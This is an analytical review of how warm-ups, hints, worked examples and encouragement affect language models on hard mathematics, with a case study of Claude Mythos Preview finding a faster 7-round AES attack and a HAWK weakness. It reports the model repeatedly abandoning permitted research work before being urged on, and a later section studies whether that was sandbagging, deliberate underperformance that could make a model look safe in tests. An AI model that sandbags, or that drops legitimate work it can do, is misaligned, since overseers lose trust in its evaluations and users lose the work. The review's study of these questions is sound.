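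An open problem on another Epoch benchmark shows how the person who wrote the prompt can get credit for a solution. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* congratulates two people who "first elicited" a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. When Epoch ran the problem in its own standard software, three other models, including the ordinary GPT-5.4, also solved it at least some of the time. The two people deserve credit for being first, but their conversation was evidently not necessary for a solution.

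### A test that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would give the same hard problem to the same model in five ways, each many times and always in a new conversation:

- a cold start
- a related warm-up, such as the flat-space equation before the black hole one
- an unrelated easy warm-up
- encouragement alone
- neutral text as long as the encouragement

The neutral text is needed because extra text can help even when it means nothing. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler, such as rows of dots or counting, raised DeepSeek V3's score on systems of equations from 31.1% to as much as 61.0%. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer, so the neutral text must go in the same place as the encouragement. DeepSeek V3 is not a reasoning model, and filler may have less effect on models that already write long reasoning.

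The unrelated warm-up is needed because earlier problems can also lower scores. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 60.83% on a competition mathematics test with no earlier conversation and 40.56% after unrelated problems, though its score on a science test rose from 63.64% to 75.25%. So if an unrelated warm-up would lower the score, a related one that leaves it unchanged might still be supplying useful mathematics. The unrelated problem should be easy, because the drop in mathematics came mostly from conversations where the model had got the first problem wrong.

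New conversations matter because when a user types "keep going" under a failed attempt, the model can still read that attempt. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance*, retested a small model on 198 problems where it had run out of space before giving an answer. It got 9% right when given the question alone, and 34% when also given its own unfinished draft without any encouragement. A test of encouragement in the middle of a conversation would therefore have to compare it with a neutral request to continue after the same failed attempt.

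All five versions should get the same amount of computation, including any used on the warm-up. The software has to keep the model working until it reaches a shared limit, because the model could otherwise stop early, as GPT-5 Pro may have done on Lupsasca's cold start. The researchers should then repeat the experiment and let the model decide when to stop. A gain that appears only in the second experiment comes from the model working longer.

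The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

runs. For a rise from 10% to 30%, this is 7.85 × 0.30 ÷ 0.04, or about 60 runs, and 300 for all five versions. Comparing four prompts with the cold start gives luck four chances to produce a false alarm, and a standard correction for this raises the number to about 84 each. At up to $300 per run, as in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, even 300 runs could cost $90,000 for a single problem.

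The test needs far more runs when successes are rare or the effect is small. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes about 765 runs per version. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives 4,670 for distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate. So the test is practical for problems that a model sometimes solves, but hardly practical for those it almost never solves, which produce the most striking stories.

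With equal computation, the main patterns would mean the following:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All five versions succeed about equally often | The original success was luck, or the effect is too small for the test to detect |
| Only the related warm-up beats the cold start | Its mathematical content helps |
| Both warm-ups help equally | Solving any problem first helps, perhaps by setting the model to work |
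| The unrelated warm-up lowers the score and the related one doesn't | The related content helps, but the longer conversation does harm |
| Encouragement helps and neutral text doesn't | The message itself matters, probably by making serious attempts more common |
| Encouragement and neutral text help equally | Extra text helps, whatever it says |

One problem may be unusual, so the researchers should use several and give each one to the model in all five ways. If they pick problems because the model failed them once, some of those failures will have been bad luck, and the scores will rise on the next try under any prompt. They should therefore use one set of runs to select the problems and a separate set to measure the effects.

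Repeating the test on successive models would show whether the help is becoming unnecessary. Naskręcki, in a post reproduced in Garry's List's *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem*, calls isolated successes like his "early birds" and expects later models to succeed much more reliably. Models have improved quickly on the benchmark as a whole. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 88% for Claude Fable 5 on a revised version. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected twelve problems and dropped seven.

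Warm-ups and encouragement can't help much when a model already solves nearly every problem without them, so each new model would also have to be tested on harder problems that it solves about one time in ten. If the prompts still helped on those problems, the newer model would have the same weakness as the old one, but on harder mathematics. If they helped only the old models on the old problems, the weakness would have gone.

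## Easier problems, worked examples and hints in controlled tests

Researchers were putting easier material in front of hard problems years before Lupsasca's black hole calculation. They mostly used school and competition problems, whose answers software can check, so they could compare success rates over hundreds of problems instead of relying on single conversations. Easier material usually helped the models of 2022 and 2023 a little, but it often lowers the scores of reasoning models unless the easier problem is closely suited to the hard one.

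### Three ways to start with something easier

The simplest warm-up is to put a few solved problems before the new one. These worked examples usually show the steps as well as the answer. In one, Elsa has five apples, Anna has two more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The solution first shows that Anna has 2 + 5 = 7 apples, then that the two have 5 + 7 = 12 together. The model then gets a different problem to solve the same way.

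Worked examples help less when the new problem needs more steps than the examples did. For such cases, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2022) had the model split a problem into easier questions and answer them in order, adding each answer to the prompt for the next. In the apple example, the solution now starts by listing two questions, how many apples Anna has and how many they have together. Another task was to join the last letters of a list of words. The model first solves "think, machine", which gives "ke", and then adds the last letter of "learning" to get "keg".

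Least-to-most prompting raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on lists of twelve words from 31.8% to 74.0%. With eight ordinary worked examples instead of two, the model reached only 38.4%, so the gain didn't come from a longer prompt. Least-to-most prompting helped less on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, where accuracy rose from 60.87% to 62.39%. Accuracy rose about six points on problems with at least five steps but fell about two points on two-step problems.

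The difficulty in mathematics was splitting the problem correctly. When the researchers did this by hand, the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had missed. Zhou and colleagues remark that a person who knows how to break a problem into simpler ones has in effect solved it. A hand-written split therefore reveals much of the solution, whereas a model shown how to split a different problem must still split the new one itself.

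In analogical prompting, the model writes the easier problems itself. Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) told models to recall a few related problems, solve them and then solve the original, in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*. In one test question, an airline hands out three steak and three fish meals at random to a crew of six, and the model must find the probability that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5 wrote and solved three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles from a container. It then used the same method on the meals and got the correct answer, 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

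On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, GPT-3.5 scored 33.9% when told to think step by step, 34.9% with five fixed worked examples and 37.3% with problems it recalled itself. In the last case the prompt contained no mathematics beyond the problem to be solved, so the gain came from knowledge the model already had or from the extra text it wrote.

The researchers also read 100 of the answers, 50 successes and 50 failures. The recalled problems were relevant and correctly solved in 35 of the successes, but also in 28 of the failures. In the other 15 successes they were irrelevant or wrong, so the model can't have needed good examples to succeed in those cases. In eight of the failures, the model followed a recalled example too closely.

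### Biology questions before mathematics

If recalled problems help because of their mathematics, irrelevant ones should help less. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, tested this by having GPT-3.5 write different kinds of material before each problem:

| What the model wrote first | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant mathematics problems | 71.5% | 33.3% |
| Random mathematics problems | 75.1% | 36.3% |
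| Random biology questions | 75.3% | 34.6% |

The relevant problems gave the worst results, even compared with questions about photosynthesis. They were also harder, and in samples of 50 that the researchers checked by hand, the model had solved 62% of them correctly, compared with 86% of the random mathematics problems.

The researchers then turned the model's examples into ordinary worked examples and replaced their answers with mostly correct ones from GPT-4. On MATH, relevant examples now scored 44.4%, against 40.0% for random mathematics examples, but GSM8K still showed no real difference. So a relevant easier problem can help with harder mathematics if its solution is right, though some of the gain may come from having a stronger model's answers in the prompt.

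It is less clear that the recalled problems helped at all, because Qin and colleagues did not test the model without any. Their 33.3% for relevant problems is four points below what Yasunaga and colleagues measured with almost the same prompt, a larger difference than the entire 3.4-point gain in the earlier study. The two teams used different samples of problems and perhaps different versions of GPT-3.5, which may explain the gap. If so, gains of three or four points in studies from that period are weak evidence.

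### Reasoning models do worse with worked examples

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its first major reasoning model, reported that worked examples consistently made the model perform worse, but gave no figures for the loss. Its advice to users was to describe only the problem and the output format they wanted.

Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, gave worked examples to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Five examples significantly lowered its average score over three runs on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Across several medical benchmarks, examples made little difference or lowered scores. These were not mathematics problems, and the model scored 96.0% on MedQA without examples, so it had little room to improve. Its scores did rise when the prompt told it to reason for longer and when the researchers took a majority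 vote over several runs, both of which add computation.

Worked examples can greatly reduce a model's accuracy in mathematics. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested reasoning models on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. One worked example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The exam has only 30 problems, so the exact size of these drops is uncertain, but accuracy fell for every model tested and also on a set of difficult science questions. An unfamiliar style of reasoning is not the cause, because some of the models had learned from text written by DeepSeek-R1 and the examples were in that same style.

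Other tests found no effect rather than harm. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) concludes that strong recent models mostly ignore the content of worked examples in mathematics, and that the examples mainly show them what format to use. *Evaluating the impact of prompting styles on LLM accuracy*, a small study of two versions of ChatGPT and of Google's Gemini, found that providing past AIME problems with detailed solutions did not significantly improve accuracy on 60 new ones. With so few problems, the study could easily have missed a gain of several points.

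DeepSeek-R1 can still learn from examples when they contain information it needs. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it sorted Amazon reviews into five levels, and its accuracy rose from 76.77% with no examples to 91.29% with 30. The examples probably showed it where the line falls between neighbouring levels, a convention that reasoning alone would not reveal. A solved competition problem seldom contains a convention needed to solve the next one.

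### Why help might turn into harm

Reasoning models may already do what the older prompts asked for. Nori and colleagues think that training has built step-by-step reasoning into o1-preview, and models may also have learned from training to try simpler cases. This would explain why examples stopped helping, but not why scores fell, since a redundant example should make no difference.

Scores could fall because an example draws the model towards a method that doesn't suit the new problem, or because the model may carry over mistakes from the earlier solution. He and colleagues' experiments with unrelated problems fit the second explanation, because most of the drop in scores followed a wrong first answer. But a correct worked example has no mistakes to carry over, so distraction is probably part of the cause too. None of these studies separates the two explanations by giving a reasoning model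 the same examples with right and wrong solutions, as Qin and colleagues nearly did with GPT-3.5.

### Models that pose their own easier problem

*Asking the Right Questions* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of warm-ups on a reasoning model. The test uses GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model first reads the hard problem and writes an easier one that might help. It then solves the easier problem separately. It is then given the hard problem along with the easier one and its solution, but without the reasoning that produced them.

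In their illustration, six coins lie in a circle, each showing heads or tails at random. The problem is to find the probability that some rotation of the circle moves every head to where a tail was. The model's easier version has four coins. The model counts the arrangements that work with no heads, one head, two heads and so on, and finds 11 out of 16. The same method solves the six-coin problem, where 30 of 64 arrangements work, a probability of 15/32.

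This example also shows that a good warm-up can mislead. With four coins, an arrangement works whenever at most half of the coins are heads. Applying that rule to six coins gives 42 arrangements and an answer of 21/32, which is wrong because only 8 of the 20 arrangements with three heads work. The smaller case suggests a method, but the model still has to solve the new part of the problem itself.

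The researchers tested the approach on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams and on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems, running each problem 20 times. They set the model to low reasoning effort for the AIME exams, which makes it think less before answering, because it already solved nearly every problem at higher settings. They used high effort for BeyondAIME.

| Help before the hard problem | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
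|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.6% | 69.8% |
| Analogical prompting | 47.4% | 43.2% | 58.6% |
| Least-to-most prompting | 55.2% | 49.3% | 64.2% |
| Its own easier problem (average) | 58.6% | 53.3% | 72.8% |
| Best of 20 random problems | 55.3% | 51.0% | 70.8% |
| Best of 20 easier problems, written at low effort | 65.0% | 55.3% | 75.2% |
| Best of 20 easier problems, written at high effort | 75.0% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

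Both older methods now lower scores, analogical prompting by about ten points on each test. Having the model first write and solve an easier problem makes no clear difference on the two AIME exams and adds three points on BeyondAIME. That gain is about two standard errors, so it is probably real but not certain. Some of it may come from the extra computation used to solve the easier problem.

The best easier problems helped much more, by about 13 points on average when the model wrote them at high effort. The researchers picked the best problem using half of the runs and measured its effect on the other half, so that lucky runs wouldn't inflate the result. The random problems served as the irrelevant warm-up that Lupsasca's experiment lacked. Even the best of 20 random problems brought no gain on average, so the benefit of the easier problems didn't come from solving just any problem first.

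The 13-point gain is less impressive for two reasons. Picking the best easier problem requires knowing the answer to the hard one, and a user with an open question doesn't have that answer. Lupsasca already had the solution when he chose the flat-space equation. The high-effort model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems itself, so it may have passed the key idea to the low-effort model through the easier problem. On BeyondAIME, where the same high-effort model wrote the easier problems and did all the solving, the best easier problems added eight points.

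Many of the other easier problems lowered the score, some by a lot. Hu and colleagues suggest that some were misleading and that others were so hard that a wrong solution ended up in the prompt. Helpful problems chosen for their effect on GPT-OSS-120B helped the smaller GPT-OSS-20B about as much as problems chosen for GPT-OSS-20B itself. They must therefore contain useful mathematics rather than just suit one model.

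The model thus seems only partly able to find good easier problems, and training seems able to improve this skill. Before training, easier problems written by Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, raised GPT-OSS-120B's average score by 0.6 points. After Qwen3-8B was trained on examples derived from 918 old AIME problems, its easier problems raised the score by 3.1 points. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote three easier problems in sequence, each meant to bridge the remaining gap, the average score was 3.9 points higher than with one.

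GPT-OSS-120B dates from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far stronger, so these gains may not carry over to them.

### Information or a change of approach

These results look less contradictory once we separate help that adds mathematics to the prompt from help that doesn't. Hand-written breakdowns of a problem and GPT-4's corrected answers both add mathematics. Telling a model to recall similar problems adds none and only changes how it approaches the task. That kind of instruction raised GPT-3.5's score by at most a few points and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by about ten. An easier problem that the model poses itself is harder to classify, because it brings in nothing from outside but gives the model a worked-out result it would not otherwise have had.

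Hints make the distinction even harder to draw, because a hint can give away the method without giving the answer. Saraeb (2025), in *Computational Experiments in Number Theory*, wrote nine styles of hint for each of 60 textbook tasks, drafting them with GPT-4 and removing anything that would spoil the answer. One task is to find the smallest whole-number solution of x² − 3y² = 1 other than x = 1, y = 0. In the hint, Saraeb tells the model to make sure it understands continued fractions and points out that x/y is close to √d for large y, where d is 3 here. This names the standard method but leaves out the answer, x = 2 and y = 1. Another task is to decide whether 130 is a sum of two squares. The hint is to factorise the number and distinguish two types of odd primes and two types of exponents, which is most of the theorem that settles the question.

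Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, reached an average accuracy of 0.88 on 30 tasks that asked for an algorithm and 0.89 on 30 that asked for a calculation when given the best single style of hint. Saraeb also reports that at least one of the nine hints brought accuracy to 0.95 or more on every task, though accuracy never rose above 0.5 on one question mentioned in the paper's appendix.

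These figures can't show that the hints helped, because the model never tried the tasks without them. Some hints only restated the question in simpler words, and the model did well with those too, so it may not have needed much help. Counting the best of nine attempts also raises the success rate, even if the hints make no difference. A model that gets a task right half the time would succeed at least once in nine attempts 99.8% of the time. The grader was another small model, which may also have made mistakes.

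The missing controls are a run with no hint and a run with a hint that only tells the model to check its work. If the model did better only when a hint named the method, continued fractions, it either lacked that information or failed to recall it. Asking the model separately what continued fractions are good for could tell these apart. If it answers correctly but didn't use them on the problem, it knew about them but failed to apply them.

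### Training on easier problems

Easier problems can also be used to train a model, so that their effect lasts beyond one conversation. In *Learning to Solve Complex Problems via Dataset Decomposition*, Zhao, Caccia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o break the solution of a hard problem into steps and write a simpler problem for each step. GPT-4o then solved each simpler problem twice, once with the original problem in view and once without, and the researchers kept the problem only if the two answers agreed. They repeated the process on the simpler problems to get even simpler ones.

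They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on the results and tested it on 500 MATH problems:

| Training | Accuracy (each ±2.2 points) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 47.2% |
| 360 original problems | 48.4% |
| The same number, with solutions by GPT-4o | 49.6% |
| 4,500 examples from the decomposition | 50.8% |
| The same 4,500, from easy to hard | 51.6% |

The differences are all in the expected direction, but neighbouring rows are too close to distinguish with this test. Ordering the problems by difficulty added 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500. Part of the gain came from GPT-4o's solutions rather than the easier problems.

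The order of problems made a somewhat larger difference in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which used logic puzzles. A model trained on puzzles with two or three characters before puzzles with four or five scored 44.8%, compared with 41.2% when it trained on a mixture from the start and 31.0% without the training. In programming, *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found only mild benefits from easier versions of hard tasks, and these benefits depended on how the training mixed difficulty levels.

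The easier problems also have to be hard enough that the model gets some attempts wrong, because this kind of training compares right and wrong attempts at the same problem. *Question Begets Question* (2026) improved a model by training it on new competition problems generated from ones it already solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts. Starting from problems it solved only one to seven times did not produce the same gain. Variants of a very hard problem tend to produce only wrong attempts, which leaves nothing to compare.

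A model trained on easier problems is tested on hard ones with no warm-up in the prompt, so any improvement comes from a change in the model itself, not from the prompt.

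## Telling a model to keep trying: Claude Mythos Preview and a weakened AES

A researcher kept Claude Mythos Preview working on a weakened version of the cipher AES with five short messages. Unlike worked examples, easier problems or hints, the messages contained no mathematics. After about a week of work, the model had found its better attack. Anthropic published the messages in July 2026, spelling mistakes included, so anyone can check what the researcher told the model.

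### Seven rounds out of ten

AES uses a secret key to scramble data in blocks of 128 bits. AES-128, the version in question, repeats the same round of operations ten times. Each round replaces every byte with another from a fixed table called the S-box, rearranges and mixes the bytes, and combines them with part of the key. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full ten provide.

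The model's attack works on seven rounds. The best earlier attack, from 2013, takes as much work as 2⁹⁹ encryptions. The new one takes between 2⁸⁹·³ and 2⁹¹·⁴, according to Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, so it is roughly 200 to 800 times faster. Both attacks also require the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ attacker-chosen blocks under one key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) calculates that this would take about 20 trillion years at a terabyte per second. The result therefore threatens no real system, and the full ten-round cipher is unaffected.

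### Five messages

An Anthropic researcher built a harness, software that let Claude Mythos Preview propose ideas and test them by experiment, and asked it to improve on the best attacks on a weakened AES. The first runs ended with the model writing that five and six rounds were "just genuinely hard" and that the target had to change. It wrote that it had found nothing because there was "nothing easy to find" in the world's most-studied block cipher.

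| What had just happened | The researcher's message | What the message did |
|---|---|---|
| The first runs gave up | Models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try" | Corrected a belief |
| The model had some new ideas for six rounds | Why not seven rounds, since the point is to beat existing approaches? | Fixed the target |
| A few hours later, the model was still looking for simple attacks | The model is as good as a top researcher and should find new attacks | Rejected easy results |
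| The next morning, the model wanted to switch to another cipher | "we don't want to change the targets", and the result must be worth publishing | Fixed the target again |
| The run continued into the night | No "low hanging fruit", only proper research | Rejected easy results and kept the run going |

The model had the main idea about three days later and spent a few more days refining the attack. By then it had written a billion tokens, which cost about $100,000.

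None of the messages contains a cryptographic technique, and the researchers were not experts in cryptography. The messages contain little encouragement. The remark about models not trying implies that the model was wrong to give up, and a later message compares the model to a top researcher. Otherwise, the messages mostly specify which cipher to attack and what kind of result to look for.

The opening message is also odd as encouragement, because it talks about "the models" and adds that "they need a good amount of prompting". It reads like advice to a manager about staff, and the model treated it that way. It rewrote the harness to instruct the workers, the copies of itself doing the research, to search for genuinely new ideas. The model therefore probably wrote much of the encouragement that the workers received.

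### Nineteen minutes out of 24 hours

The main idea came from a single worker, whose reasoning appears in Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026). The model rewrote this transcript for readability but kept every action in order.

The worker's brief, which the model probably wrote, was to find an entirely new kind of attack on six rounds, although the researcher had asked for seven. It excluded five known families of attack, listed nine suggested directions to explore and allowed 24 hours. It also included instructions not to worry about beating the record and to "Invent a game" instead.

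The worker began with the notes of its predecessors, who had tested about 200 variants of known attacks on six rounds without beating the record. Four earlier workers with the same role had all looked for patterns based on adding bytes. The worker noticed that none of them had tracked a quantity based on multiplying and dividing bytes, although the S-box itself starts with a division: it replaces a byte x with 1/x and then mixes the bits of the result. (Arithmetic on bytes follows special rules, so that the answer is always another byte.) The worker therefore chose to track a quantity called the cross-ratio of four bytes:

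(a − c)(b − d) ÷ [(a − d)(b − c)].

Replacing four numbers with their inverses leaves their cross-ratio unchanged. In ordinary arithmetic, for example, the cross-ratio of 1, 2, 3 and 5 is 1.5, and so is the cross-ratio of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5. Adding the same number to all four, as AES does with each byte of the key, doesn't change the cross-ratio either.

The resulting pattern lasted two rounds for all 1,000 random keys the worker tried, but the task required four. The S-box's bit mixing destroys the cross-ratio, and the worker concluded that nothing else it could track in single bytes would last longer. It reported that it had no attack and stopped after about 19 minutes, 1.3% of the time allowed. It had said its budget was running low and had headed its last notebook entry "Hour 6", so it seems to have had little idea how much time had passed.

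Later workers turned the idea into an attack on seven rounds, using one of the families that the brief had ruled out. In a meet-in-the-middle attack on AES, the attacker first builds a huge table of the patterns that the middle four rounds can produce. The attacker then guesses part of the key, uses the guess to undo the outer rounds, and looks up the resulting pattern in the table. The 2013 attack has to guess nine bytes of the key. One of them affects the comparison through an unknown number s, which turns each value d on the table's side into

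g = s² × (1/d) + s.

So g is 1/d multiplied by one constant, plus another constant. A fingerprint that does not depend on either constant will match for any value of s, so the attacker does not have to try all 256 possible values of that byte.

An example with ordinary numbers shows why such a fingerprint is possible. Multiplying 1, 2 and 4 by 3 and adding 5 gives 8, 11 and 17. The second and third numbers exceed the first by 1 and 3 before the change and by 3 and 9 after it, so the ratio of the differences is 3 both times. The model called its version of this trick the Möbius Bridge, after the mathematician August Möbius.

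The bridge alone would not have produced a faster attack. The 2013 attack needs 1,280 table lookups to check each guess, while the obvious way to calculate the new fingerprint needs about 524,000 operations. That is about 410 times as many, which more than cancels the gain of 256. The model found a shortcut that needs only 1,690 lookups, making the new attack about 194 times faster than the old one (256 × 1,280 ÷ 1,690). Further shortcuts reduced the number of lookups to 395 and raised the gain to about 830.

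These figures are based on lookup counts. From timings on a real computer, Nasr and Carlini estimate a speedup of about 360 times, or about 115 times if the old attack uses the same shortcuts. Either way, the attack depended as much on the days of work after the discovery as on the discovery itself.

### Which messages could have mattered

The remark that models don't try is the easiest to connect with a change, because the model rewrote the harness in response. But the workers' task then changed from trying variants of known attacks to inventing something, so any improvement could have come from the new task rather than from greater confidence.

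The choice of seven rounds probably mattered because the record there was slow enough for the idea to beat. At six rounds, the record is a different kind of attack that takes only about 2³⁷ encryptions, and saving one guess in a meet-in-the-middle attack would hardly have beaten it. The model's first runs had already included seven rounds, so the choice was not a hint about something it had overlooked.

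The refusal to switch ciphers was necessary for this result, because work on another cipher would not have produced an attack on AES. But the model's suggestion to switch may still have been reasonable. It later attacked 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published attack on that version needs 2⁹⁸ pairs of texts. The model's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ texts and recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas its AES attack can't be run in practice.

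The messages that rejected easy results may have stopped the workers from settling for attacks that didn't beat the record. They also added computation by keeping the model working. Anthropic reports no run with the same amount of computation but no encouragement, so we can't separate the effect of encouragement from that of extra computation or chance.

Such a run would cost about another $100,000, but researchers could answer part of the question for much less, because it should become clear early on whether the model is making a serious attempt. They could start the original harness 50 times with the remark about models not trying and 50 times without it, stop each run after an hour, and count how often the model declares the task impossible. This would show whether the remark makes serious attempts more common, but not whether those attempts would succeed.

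People also disagree about how much credit the researchers deserve. Anthropic says the model found the attack "almost entirely autonomously", whereas *An improved attack on 7-round AES* emphasises that people chose the problem and rejected easier targets. Both descriptions are fair. Nasr and Carlini credit the model with the bridge, the shortcuts and the arguments for their correctness, but at least twice it would have abandoned the problem if a person had not objected.

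### A second worker instead of a second message

The other main result in Anthropic's report concerns HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved in *HAWK* that knowing a certain kind of symmetry of this lattice would make the scheme far easier to break, but finding such a symmetry was still an open problem.

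Claude Mythos Preview found one. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) estimate that this lowers the number of operations needed to recover a key from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512, and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. They also recovered a key for the much smaller HAWK-256 in a few hours on one server. The work took about 60 hours and again cost about $100,000.

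Two workers looked into the key idea. One soon rejected it as infeasible, while the other kept going and made it work. They exchanged messages until they agreed the attack was effective. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use.

As with AES, the model rejected something it was able to do, but this time another copy corrected the mistake. Both workers had the same weights, so the rejection is weak evidence about the model's ability. If each worker wrongly rejected a good idea 70% of the time, independently of the others, two workers would both reject it 49% of the time, and five would all reject it 17% of the time. Adding workers probably helps less than this, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Still, a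 harness that assigns several workers to each idea can do some of what the researcher's messages did for AES.

HAWK may also have been an easier target. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that only one modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, adds that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. He also says that a human reached similar results later that week. The designers have since withdrawn HAWK from the US standards competition.

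The AES attack also had a precedent. In 2010, three cryptographers noticed that one unknown key byte only changes the order of the values in the pattern, so they used a fingerprint that ignores order and no longer had to guess that byte. The Möbius Bridge does the same for a byte on the other side of the table. In both cases, the published literature already pointed towards the solution, so the model did not need mathematical hints from the researchers.

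### Why the model gave up

The researcher assumed that the model underestimated its own ability. That is possible, since it later succeeded, but in the published refusals the model cites the difficulty of AES and how much it has been studied, not its own limits. Those are reasons to expect anyone to fail. Underestimating its ability also doesn't easily explain why the model went back to simple attacks within hours of being corrected. The correction may not have reached every worker, because each new one starts without the earlier conversation.

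Perhaps the model was making a sensible judgment about a famous cipher. AES has been a standard since 2001, and nobody had improved the seven-round attack for this amount of data since 2013. The model was also right that there was nothing easy to find, as the billion tokens show. If it had put the chance of success at 5% for every $100,000, the expected cost of one success would have been $2 million, and most users would want it to stop. It learned from the messages that this user wanted a hard, publishable result and would accept long odds. If the model was being sensible, the messages changed its view of what the researcher wanted rather than its view of its own ability.

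The HAWK episode fits this explanation. HAWK was a newer scheme with a promising lead in the literature, and Anthropic doesn't mention the model refusing to work on it. But the comparison is weak because the two projects had different researchers and harnesses.

The model may also have had a habit of stopping early. The clearest evidence is the worker that ended after 19 minutes. It started without refusing or doubting itself, then wrote a tidy explanation of why its idea could go no further and treated the job as finished. A model may learn to do this in training if most tasks are short and it gets credit for handing in something complete. If the model stopped out of habit, the wording of the messages hardly mattered, and software that automatically sent "continue" might have worked as well. Better training could also remove such a habit, as Goedecke expects it will for the need for reassurance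 in general.

More than one of these explanations probably applies. A sensible judgment about AES best explains the first refusals, and a habit of stopping early best explains the 19-minute run. The evidence that the model underestimated itself is weaker. Researchers could test for this by telling the model, in a new run, that human experts had recently improved the seven-round attack but not published the method. The model would then have no reason to think the problem was impossible, so if it still refused to try, doubt about its own ability would be a more likely cause.

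### Giving up and hiding ability

A model that fails and then succeeds after a few messages may also have been hiding its ability. Safety researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*, and they worry about it because it could make a dangerous model look safe in tests. It can produce the same scores as giving up too early, but the model's expectations are different:

| Explanation | What the model expects if it tries | What should change the result |
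|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about its ability | It will fail | Evidence that it can do this kind of work |
| Sensible judgment about the problem | Anyone would probably fail | News that an improvement exists, or a user who accepts long odds |
| Habit of stopping early | Possibly nothing definite | Any instruction to continue |
| Hiding ability | It could succeed | A change in what it gains or loses by succeeding |

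In the first two cases, the model honestly reports an expectation that is wrong or too cautious. A model with a habit of stopping early may not have considered whether more work would help. Only a model that hides its ability does worse on purpose and misleads the user about the reason.

The published evidence doesn't look like a model hiding what it could do. The researcher's messages offered no reward and changed nothing about the consequences of success, yet the model went back to work each time. The worker that had the main idea described it in detail, listed the commands for repeating its experiments and reported that it had missed the four-round target. A worker trying to keep the attack from being found could have left the idea out of its notes.

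This evidence is limited because the transcript covers one run and the model rewrote it. The full reasoning from the first runs, in which the model declared the problem impossible, would be more informative. It might show, for example, that the model was reluctant to attack a cipher that protects much of the internet and used difficulty as an excuse. The messages make this less likely, since none of them said the work was harmless. A stronger test would give the model an equally famous and difficult problem with no security implications. If it gave up just as quickly, concern about harm probably wouldn't explain why it gave up on AES.

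## Praise, threats and tips on benchmark questions

Like the researcher who urged on Claude Mythos Preview, the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano has suggested that encouragement helps with mathematics. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he says that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions, seemed to do better when the prompt included something like "You can do this". "We don't know why," he said. Controlled tests of praise, threats and offers of money have mostly found small average effects that differ between models.

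### What the AlphaEvolve team measured

AlphaEvolve uses a language model to write programs that search for a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of points. Other software runs each program and scores the result, and the language model then writes variations on the best programs. Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and two DeepMind mathematicians tried the system on 67 problems in 2025. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36.

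Gómez-Serrano described an impression, but a caption in the same article states it as an established finding. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) compared searches with different numbers of processor threads and different language models, but these comparisons did not vary the tone of the prompt. Testing praise the same way would have been cheap. They repeated one of these searches 100 times, and on the same problem a low-cost language model beat the published record for a few dollars in total. They also write that they got better at prompting AlphaEvolve with practice, so they may have added the encouraging phrases at the same time as better advice.

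The paper reports that AlphaEvolve always performed much better for users who were experts on the problem, and that an insightful piece of expert advice almost always improved the results significantly. This evidence also comes mostly from the team's experience, but they describe one direct comparison.

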